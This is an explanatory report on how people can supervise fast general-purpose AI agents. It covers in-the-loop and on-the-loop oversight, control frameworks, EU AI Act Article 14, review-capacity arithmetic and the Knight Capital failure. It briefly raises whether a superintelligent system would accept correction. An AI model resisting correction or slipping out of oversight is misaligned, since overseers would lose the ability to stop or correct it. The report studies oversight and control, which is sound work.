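# Human Oversight of General-Purpose AI Systems That Act Faster Than People Can Review

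## What is the control problem for general-purpose AI?

The control problem for general-purpose AI is how people can limit, change or stop what such a system does in time for it to matter. It has become pressing because these systems now carry out long tasks on their own, in many fields, and often faster than a person can read the record of the work. People have long supervised machines either by approving each action in advance or by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Both methods were developed for machines that did one known job at a pace a person could follow.

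Oversight is the work of noticing, judging and correcting what an AI system does, before, during or after it acts. Control is the power to limit, change or stop the system's actions in time. The person responsible for oversight, called the overseer, is often the user. A person may be able to stop a system but not know that it needs stopping, or may notice a problem but be unable to act on it.

### General-purpose systems and AI agents

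A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including some that its makers did not list in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims that drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants in May 2026, applies the term to systems that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. This includes chat systems and models that handle images, audio, video or robot movements. It excludes self-driving cars because driving, though hard, is a single task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large international review of the evidence, uses much the same definition.

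The difference between narrow and general-purpose systems matters for supervision because the designer of a narrow system knows what it is for and can write down beforehand what it must never do. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks people will give a general-purpose system, so there is no complete list of the ways it could get them wrong.

An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools that it uses to carry out a goal. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an agent as a large language model joined to an "action layer". The model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan. The action layer is the software that executes the plan using tools, files, memory and outside services.

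Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to remove the duplicates from a customer list. The model produces a plan to open the file, find matching entries, delete the spare copies, and save. It then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format to open a particular file or run particular code. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next call. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message saying that the list is clean.

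During that run, the agent decided what counts as a duplicate, which the manager had not specified. Passi and Singh describe this as handing over discretion, the judgment of how to do a task, along with the action itself. They call the difference between the request and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The model may turn a sound goal into a bad plan, such as merging two customers who share a name, and even a sound plan may go wrong when the software carries it out.

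### The argument from speed

The worry that machines might outpace their supervisors is much older than language models. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is its classic statement. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. His paper disputes the common reassurance that a machine must always remain open to human interference because nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

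Wiener's argument rests on machines' far greater speed and precision over a limited range of work, and does not require them to be cleverer than people. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to do it. The machine therefore stays open to human criticism in theory, but in practice the criticism comes too late to have any effect. Wiener compares this to a driver who sees an obstacle but reaches for the brake only after the car has hit the wall. He held that human understanding of machines would have to develop in step with their performance to avert disaster.

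Learning made the difficulty worse, and his evidence came from checkers programs. The simplest ones scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained or lost and the pieces' freedom to move, and then played the move with the highest score. A learning program also stopped from time to time, reviewed earlier games and changed the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen every factor but still could not foresee its play.

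Four months later, Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who developed IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He may have been right about where a machine's aims come from, but his reply doesn't address the point about time, because a program that follows its instructions exactly can still finish before anyone notices that the instructions were bad.

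Wiener also distinguished having an off switch from knowing when to use it. People act by feedback, sensing the results of their actions and adjusting, so the power to change a machine's course is not enough if nobody has the information that would prompt the change. He compared this problem to locomotor ataxia. Unlike a paralysed patient, a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons no longer signal the body's position. The overseer of a fast machine can be in a similar situation. Even if the off switch works, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

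In one of Wiener's examples, the problem develops over months. A factory owner sets the plant to make as many bottles as possible, and unsold stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner is ruined because the news reaches him too slowly for the rate at which bottles pile up. Wiener concluded that this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

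The same article contains a warning that later writers on AI have often repeated. If people use a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the data to step in before it finishes, they "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. The warning rests on irrevocability as well as speed. Late criticism keeps much of its value where people can undo an action, so its usefulness for overseeing an agent depends heavily on how much of the agent's work can be undone.

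### Three problems with one name

Researchers in different fields use the phrase "control problem" to mean different things, and arguments about one often do not apply to the others.

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, "the control problem" refers to what happens to the operator. Someone who supervises a reliable machine tends to trust it too much and miss the rare failure. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. Less reliable machines cause less complacency, because people who expect mistakes keep looking for them. For AI agents, the important question is how well a person approves or monitors actions under these conditions, which has to be tested by experiment.

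Writers on the long-term future of AI use the term for a different problem, that of a highly capable system pursuing a goal nobody intended. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this sense well known. According to the book's summary in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, sponsors have always had the problem of getting employees to carry out their wishes, and developers now have a similar problem with AI. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, retells computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. People disagree about how much to fear. The article *Don’t worry about superintelligence* grants that some threat remains but argues that it is rational to proceed as if people will solve the problem.

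Only a small part of the debate about the control problem concerns human oversight of the agents now in use. An overseer has to notice when an agent's work differs from what the user meant, whatever the cause. How to build the right goals into a system and whether a superintelligence would accept correction are questions for other research.

The main concern here is the practical problem of supervising a system that is already at work. An agent has access to real files and accounts, and the person responsible for it has to find and correct its mistakes while that is still possible. Even when the person is alert and the agent does roughly what the user asked, supervision can fail if the agent makes a serious mistake and finishes before the person has understood it.

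The practical problem and the problem of wrong goals both go back to the 1960 warning. Nyholm traces the debate about goals to it and quotes the famous sentence, but replaces the clause about speed and missing data with an ellipsis. The omitted clause changes the emphasis, because it makes people's inability to step in later the reason they must get the purpose right beforehand. It also implies that the better people can supervise a system, the less they need a perfect statement of its goal.

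### Control that prevents, oversight that repairs

Laws and standards on AI call for human oversight without making clear what counts as oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "oversight" and "control", found widespread confusion, and proposed a distinction. They use "control" for operational measures that take effect before or while a system runs, to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the event, or at the level of management and policy, that detects and remedies failures or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. They use "supervision" for the two together.

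Engineers control a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for any person to watch and correct, by defining its permitted behavior in advance and building in the limits. Oversight can help when a mistake can still be undone. A bank, for example, stops some fraudulent payments as they happen and misses others, but it can sometimes find a missed payment soon enough to reverse it.

In practice, oversight and control need each other. Monitoring software may flag an odd pattern and alert a person, which Manheim and Homewood class as oversight, but the alert prevents nothing unless that person can block the system's actions. Control requires someone to define limits beforehand or judge on the spot. Engineers can define limits for a fuel injector because they can describe every situation that matters. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls that limit failure becomes impossible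 when the context changes and the range of action has no fixed bounds, at least until researchers have reliable models of the world in which the system acts. Their claim seems right for a complete guarantee but too strong for partial limits, since a company can deny an agent the right to delete files without first describing everything the agent might do.

Speed is only one of the obstacles they identify. A person could in principle watch every edit a language model makes to a complex program, but Manheim and Homewood doubt that this would be meaningful oversight, since even the program's own developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Automated tests can catch some of the damage, but slowing the model down would not by itself give reviewers that understanding.

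Whether a task counts as oversight or control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory inspector who rejects faulty parts is overseeing the production system if the inspector is considered separate from it, but controlling it if the inspector is considered part of it. Manheim and Homewood concede this but reply that the choice still affects how managers run the process. Similarly, when an AI agent waits for a person's approval, most people would call the approval human oversight, while in Manheim and Homewood's scheme it is a form of control. This report uses the broader meaning of oversight because it is more convenient for AI agents. Oversight here means noticing, judging and correcting, whenever they happen, and control means the power on which that work depends.

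### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh break effective oversight into four conditions. The overseer needs adequate *knowledge* of what the system can do, where it tends to fail, and which settings exist and what they change. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret the agent's work, including its assumptions and intermediate steps as well as the final output. *Control* is a real ability to direct the work, for example by restricting the agent's tools and data or ruling out certain actions. *Timely intervention* means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

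Intervention depends on the other three, but it gets most of the attention in the products that Passi and Singh observed. The reason they give is that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", saying that the system requests permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it at any point.

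In the customer list example, an interrupt button alone would give the sales manager little control. Suppose the manager has a pause button and a progress bar. The manager lacks knowledge, because they don't know that the agent treats any two entries with the same name as one customer. They also lack observation, because the bar shows that the run is 60 percent complete but not which entries have been deleted. The button gives them no direction over the work, since it can halt the run but cannot make the agent compare addresses as well or forbid it to delete entries without a backup. Nothing the manager knows or sees would prompt them to press the button, and pressing it would not restore the customers already lost.

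Even a careful check of the result may not reveal a problem with the method. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent produced an acceptable number using a method that the scientists rejected.

The four conditions are more useful for diagnosis than for measurement. They rest on earlier scholarship and on fieldwork centered on one laboratory, and terms such as "adequate" and "sufficient" have no threshold. The conditions therefore do not specify how many agents one person can supervise, or at what pace. Passi and Singh also acknowledge that applying them involves a tradeoff, since an agent loses much of its practical value if users must review every action, but oversight becomes nominal if users see too little.

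### Whether more control is always better

Nyholm argues that discussions of AI tend to assume, wrongly, that more control is always better. Control has several dimensions: whether a thing does what a person wants, how well the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and easily they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. A person may have a lot of one and little of another, and different people may hold different kinds of control. In the example, the manager can stop the agent, but only the developer can alter the model.

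Part of the objection is moral. Controlling another person is wrong in itself, so Nyholm finds something distasteful in wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person, because of what such control would symbolize. However, many philosophers consider self-control good in itself, and an organization that keeps its AI systems under control may be exercising an extended form of it. The worry about humanlike robots hardly applies to a software agent that edits files. Nyholm says that control over AI systems that are purely tools is typically good as a means, and that losing it is typically risky.

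A different example, which he takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, applies directly to agents. A self-driving car obeys every spoken order immediately. A passenger on a highway tells it to stop, and it stops in the middle of the road and causes a major crash. The passenger had full control, which made everyone on the road less safe. Similarly, a person who halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may end up with two incomplete copies and no easy way to tell which entries are current. For work like that, a stop command is safe only if the designers have also provided points where the agent can stop cleanly, or a way to restore the records to their original state.

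## How do in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision work?

The two traditional forms of supervision differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine prepares an action and waits until somebody approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by default while a person watches and can step in.

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and senses the result. Some writers add human in command, also called human over the loop, to in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision. In this arrangement, people stand outside the cycle, decide whether, where and within what limits to use a system, and review its overall results. If they do nothing during a run, the system keeps running within those limits.

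### One deletion under three arrangements

Suppose a small company asks an AI agent to clear unused storage from its cloud account. The agent deletes some old log files, then finds a database of past orders that nobody has opened for 90 days. It classifies the database as unused, although the company's accountant needs it once a year for the tax return. The agent then writes a tool call to delete the database.

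If the office manager is in the loop, the software holds the call and shows a prompt with the database's name, size and monthly cost, and the agent's reason for deleting it. The manager can refuse before any data is lost. If the manager is at lunch, the agent waits and the company keeps paying for the storage. The prompt includes the 90 days but not the accountant, so the manager has to remember the tax return. Once the manager approves the deletion, the prompt doesn't make it any easier to reverse.

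On-the-loop supervision could take two forms here. The agent might announce that it will delete the database in ten minutes unless someone objects. A manager who reads the notice in time has the same choice as before, but if the manager is away, the agent deletes the database. Alternatively, the agent might delete the database immediately and record the deletion in its activity log. A manager who reads the log a minute later can stop further deletions but needs a backup to restore the database, and an agent clearing unused storage may already have deleted the old backups.

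A manager in command makes the important decisions before the run. They might give the agent access only to log files, in which case the cloud software rejects the call to delete the database, and the manager may first learn of the attempt from a weekly report. Or they might set up the account to hold deleted items for 30 days. The database then disappears from normal use without anyone reviewing the deletion, and the manager can restore it only if somebody notices within 30 days, but the accountant may not look for it until spring.

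### What each arrangement assumes

Each arrangement works only under certain conditions.

| | In the loop | On the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | The work can wait for an answer. | The person can notice, decide and act before the harm is complete. | People can set limits before the run, and problems within those limits can wait for the next review. |
| **Attention** | The person considers each request, including the hundredth. | The person keeps watching through long periods when nothing goes wrong. | People concentrate when they set limits and when they review results. |
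| **Knowledge** | The request, or something the person can easily check, shows whether the action is right. | A mistake looks different from normal work on the screen. | People can foresee which kinds of action would do serious harm. |
| **Reversibility** | A refused action needs no undoing, but an approved mistake may be permanent. | The person can undo whatever the system finishes before they step in. | People can undo harmful actions that the limits allow, or can bear the loss. |

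It is easy to underestimate how much someone needs to know to approve an action, because steps that each look reasonable can combine to cause harm that no single approval prompt shows. The manager might approve deleting some old backups because the database is still there. An hour later, they might approve deleting the database because they believe it has backups.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

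The ideas behind these arrangements are older than their names and began as a way to deal with communication delays. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back. Operators controlling a remote arm with that kind of delay tended to make a small movement, wait for the result, and then move again. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues proposed putting a computer at the far end that could do a short task by itself. The computer would run the fast control loop next to the machine, while the person assigned tasks and received reports at a slower pace. Sheridan called this supervisory control, and it was a practical way to handle the problem Wiener had warned about, in which two controllers work together on very different time scales.

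Sheridan gave the supervisor five jobs. The person *plans* what the machine should do and *teaches* it the plan through instructions it can follow. While the machine works, the person *monitors* it for failures and *intervenes* to stop it, take over or give new instructions. Afterwards, the person *learns* from the record to plan better next time. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" mostly describe monitoring and intervening, while "human in command" puts more weight on the other three jobs. A manager who types "clear the unused storage" has done very little planning or teaching. Some researchers doubt that the scheme suits general-purpose models at all.

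In a 1978 report on undersea vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does all the deciding. From level 2 to level 4 the computer lists options, suggests one and finally selects one, but nothing happens unless the person acts. The middle of the scale contains the arrangements that matter most for agents:

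- At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level 6, the computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
- At level 7, the computer does the whole job and then has to report what it did.

Above level 7, the computer reports only if the person asks (level 8) or only if it decides that the person should know (level 9). At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all. In the storage example, the approval prompt is level 5, the ten-minute notice is level 6 and the line in the log is level 7.

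Sheridan and two colleagues revised the scale in 2000. They applied it separately to gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer could let an agent search the account freely but require approval for deletions. They also changed level 6, which now gives the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The 1978 wording guaranteed a usable veto, but a system that allowed half a second would satisfy the 2000 wording.

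Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the scale does not mark its most important boundary, which lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the action needs the person's approval, but at level 6 it can go ahead without it. They regard this as a change in the kind of role the person has, although the numbering makes it look like one more step up in machine authority.

### How weapons policy uses the terms

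The terms have a long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* described a weapon with a human in the loop as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input. The report also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

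The US Department of Defense issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in the same month. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. Its definitions don't use the word "loop", but commentators usually match them to the three terms:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon (in the loop) engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
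- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon (on the loop) selects targets itself but lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- Any other *autonomous* weapon (out of the loop) can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

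Semi-autonomous weapons fit "in the loop" only loosely, because they include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their target after launch. The operator approves the target but not each thing the missile does on the way. The directive is strict, however, about what counts as selecting a target group. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but naming a model of tank is not enough. By that standard, a manager who approves the deletion of four named files has made a selection, while one who tells an agent to clear "unused storage" has only named a class of things.

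Under the directive, autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets. A similar Department of Defense rule in 2012 ruled out selecting people as targets. The exemption covers situations in which the operator has the least time to intervene, so much of the safety has to come from limits on place, purpose and target that people set in advance.

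The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. Many participants in the international debate prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which also has no generally accepted definition. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces that phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. International forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons either (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

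The American definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The paper argues that the definition should also cover software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense to ask about safeguards in case a revision curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

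### The European definitions and where usages conflict

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought all three terms into general AI policy with its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. It defined human in the loop as the ability of a person to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. Human on the loop meant the ability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system's operation. Human in command meant the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it.

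These definitions depend on what people are able to do, rather than on what happens if they do nothing. In the ten-minute notice example, the database disappears unless the manager objects, so the manager is on the loop if we classify supervision by what happens when people do nothing. But the manager can also intervene in every decision, which the expert group called in the loop. The group's categories also overlap. It put intervention during design under "on the loop", although limits on a system's use belong to "in command", and it put ensuring that people can override a decision under "in command".

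The terms also vary between fields. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law article, lists "corrective roles" among the jobs of a human in the loop, while Baum and Laux treat correction as the distinguishing feature of a human on the loop. They also point out that in machine learning, "human in the loop" can mean a person who labels training examples that a model is unsure about. A company's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means very little unless the company explains what its system does when that human fails to respond.

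### Baum and Laux's gate and switch

Baum and Laux try to distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop supervision by what a person's contribution causes. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them. Baum and Laux call this role *constitutive* and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this role *corrective* and compare the person to a switch.

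A decision that requires a signature cannot take effect without a person, even if signing has become routine. When a monitor watches and chooses not to intervene, the decision would have taken effect without them. Baum and Laux still consider this monitoring useful, because the monitor would have stopped a bad decision. When a monitor does intervene, the new outcome depends on them as it would on an approver. The two roles can therefore feel alike during an intervention, although only the approver is needed for every decision.

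One person can have several roles at once, each for a different process. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, a company could approve an agent's deletions one by one, watch it move files, and set its access rights in advance, all for the same job.

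On-the-loop roles can be divided further by timing. *Synchronous* supervision allows a person to act before a decision takes effect, *asynchronous* supervision means reviewing decisions later to improve future ones, and *anticipatory* supervision means setting limits beforehand and revising them in light of results. Review is synchronous if it happens before the decision takes effect, even if that is hours after the decision was made. For example, if deletions took effect only at midnight, a manager who checked the list at 5 p.m. could still prevent a mistake.

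Reviewing an AI system's output after it has reached the user helps future users more than the person affected by a mistake. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read records of its conversations with 159 students and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Any bad explanation had already reached the student by the time a tutor read it. The course team used the feedback to update the assistant only once during the study, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made a difference.

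Baum and Laux conclude that proper human oversight is an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. In their account, a person who has to click "approve" for every decision but exercises no real judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer.

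That example shows that approval is not enough for oversight, but it doesn't show that an approver cannot be an overseer. An inattentive monitor also fails to oversee, and an approver who investigates every request seems to meet the wording of Baum and Laux's definition. Ruling out approvers requires a further premise, that oversight is by definition external to the process. People who use "oversight" to include approval can reject that premise and still accept everything Baum and Laux say about rubber stamps.

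Their point about conflicting roles is more persuasive. Someone who must approve each step is also helping to get the work done, and may lose the detachment needed to question it. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to do both jobs, but recommend adding an independent overseer at another level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three such levels: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system performs across many tasks, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. In the storage example, the manager could approve deletions while an IT administrator reviewed them every month and a records officer checked that the company was keeping what the law requires.

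An overseer also needs some ability to judge a case independently of the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an AI warning system in intensive care and gradually comes to assess risk as the system does. The clinician can still override the system, but the system has partly shaped the judgment behind the override.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns human oversight into a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. It places the duty on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

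- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence says it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

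Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of decisions per person or a share of errors that overseers must catch. Baum and Laux acknowledge that such thresholds are hard to set without an agreed measure of "safe enough".

They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". On their reading, Article 22 is concerned with whether a person takes part in the decision, while Article 14 requires a person who can intervene effectively. The difference is real but smaller than they suggest. European data protection authorities have long held that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22. Article 14 also requires,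 with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. A separate chapter of the 2024 Act, in force since August 2025, requires their providers to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act has no special category for agents. An agent comes under Article 14 if its intended purpose is high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or if it serves as a safety component in certain products or critical infrastructure. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider under the Act, with a provider's duties.

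Whether Article 14 applies therefore depends on how a system is used, and an agent's speed or independence is not enough to bring it under the article. As Faas and colleagues note, Article 14 may require oversight when AI helps to grade students, though the same model would probably fall outside it when it only explained an exercise. The agent that deletes the company's database would normally fall outside it too, even if the loss put the company out of business.

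The EU has also postponed the requirement. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. As of December 2026, a company in the EU that uses an agent to screen job applicants therefore has almost a year before Article 14 applies.

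## How much machine activity can one person review?

Even an overseer who never tires or misjudges an action faces two limits, both of which can largely be calculated. *Throughput* is the number of actions a person can check in a given time. *Latency* is the delay between an action and the person's response to it. Either can be a problem on its own, since an overseer may check every action but still respond too late, or have plenty of time to respond but too many actions to check. Real people miss some of the faults they look at, so calculations for an ideal overseer give an upper limit.

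### Throughput

The share of actions a person can review is their review capacity divided by the number of actions the agents take, up to a maximum of one. Suppose an agent takes an action every 5 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. The agent takes 720 actions an hour and the person can check 120, or a sixth of them. Ten such agents take 7,200 actions an hour, and the person can check less than 2 percent of them.

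The form of supervision determines what happens to the rest. With a human in the loop, the person reviews every action, but the agents slow to the person's pace. A single agent then takes 35 seconds per action, including the check, and completes about 103 actions an hour instead of 720. Ten agents share the person's 120 checks an hour, so each completes only 12 actions in that time, a sixtieth of its normal speed. With a human on the loop, the ten agents keep their speed, but more than 98 percent of their actions go unchecked.

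Checking the rest later doesn't solve the problem, because the backlog keeps growing. One agent adds 600 unchecked actions every hour, and a person would need 48 hours to check all of an eight-hour run. Low throughput also delays the checks. A person who takes the actions in order reaches the last action of the first hour five hours after it happened.

Working faster helps only up to a point, because a person checking everything that ten agents do would have half a second per action. A more promising approach is to check larger pieces of work, such as a finished document instead of every edit, or to check only the actions that matter. If one action in 60 could do real damage, ten agents would produce 120 such actions an hour, which is the most one person can check. The person would have no spare time, and something else would have to identify those actions first.

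### Latency and the Knight Capital loss

A check can prevent harm only if a person has time to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm becomes irreversible. In Wiener's example, a driver doesn't meet this condition because the car hits the wall before they brake. Liu and Xu's account of human control similarly requires informed choices within an adequate time.

This condition does not depend on how many actions an agent takes. An agent that writes one email a day produces almost nothing to review, but if it sends the email as soon as it finishes writing, nobody can prevent a mistake. Another agent might make thousands of edits an hour to a document with a full version history. Nobody could read them all, but a person who finds a bad edit a month later can still restore the old text.

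People can run out of time to correct even a narrow automated system, which is supposed to be the easiest kind to supervise. On August 1, 2012, an automated order router at the American brokerage Knight Capital bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

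The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or software switch, that had formerly turned Power Peg on, but a technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers. When customers' orders with that flag reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests because its counter no longer worked.

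From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Each minute added an average of about $10 million to the eventual loss. Nobody could have checked the trades one by one, but comparing the orders going in with the orders coming out would have exposed the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no such check. Knight's problem was therefore latency much more than throughput, and it was slow to notice the fault, understand it and act on it.

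The earliest signs came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before the losses began.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of shares building up in one account. But the account collected shares from several sources, and staff could not quickly work out where these came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the account's $2 million limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had not linked that limit to anything that would stop the orders.

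Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the problem worse by causing those servers to start Power Peg too.

An attentive person could have prevented the loss by reading the emails, so the machine's speed was not the only cause. Once trading began, though, even the people who had noticed the problem could not understand it in time. Staff could have limited the loss by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault, but they had no clear guidance on when to do so. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the Knight case illustrates why. Knight agreed to pay $12 million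 to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers faced a version of this question with robots long before people ran teams of AI agents. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, worked on ways to estimate how many robots one person could operate. This number is known as *fan-out*. It depends on the *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and the *interaction time*, which is how long the person needs to set it right again:

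fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The same formula applies to agents. Suppose a person can leave an agent alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes to review its work and give it new instructions. While the first agent runs, the person can spend 4 minutes on each of five others before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six.

Six is a best case because it requires the agents to take turns perfectly. If all six ask for help at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. If the times never varied, this would happen only once, because helping the agents one after another would space out their next requests. But real tasks vary in length, so requests keep overlapping.

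A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the delays and lost work. It assumes that both times vary randomly around the same averages, with many short times and a few long ones. With six agents, each request waits nearly 6 minutes on average, and the six together complete less work than five that never had to wait. The person is still idle about a fifth of the time, because sometimes no agent needs help. Running only four agents cuts the average wait to about two and a half minutes.

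Agents that stop while they wait for the person get less work done, but letting them carry on, as they do with a human on the loop, is less safe because each agent then runs unattended for almost 26 minutes on average, when 20 was supposed to be the limit. Switching between agents also takes time. If the person needs 2 extra minutes each time to remember what an agent was doing, the interaction time rises to 6 minutes and the best case falls from six agents to four.

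The formula also doesn't show how little of the work the person sees. At one action every 5 seconds, an agent takes 240 actions in 20 minutes, so a 4-minute review allows one second for each. The person is instead reading a summary or looking at the result. Checking every action for 30 seconds would take two hours, and fan-out would fall to just above one.

Review time also depends on the kind of work. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent, whose work comes with tests and a record of every change, may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through someone's account. A person might therefore manage six coding agents but only two that handle customer accounts.

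The neglect time is harder to estimate, and it cannot be taken directly from tests of what agents can do. One well-known measure from such tests is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Zhu and Cai explain that this measures how complex a task is and does not show how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended. A system with an eight-hour time horizon might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, or it might delete the wrong folder within the first five minutes. A system that fails half the time is also far too unreliable for many uses, and the test tasks are tidier than ordinary work.

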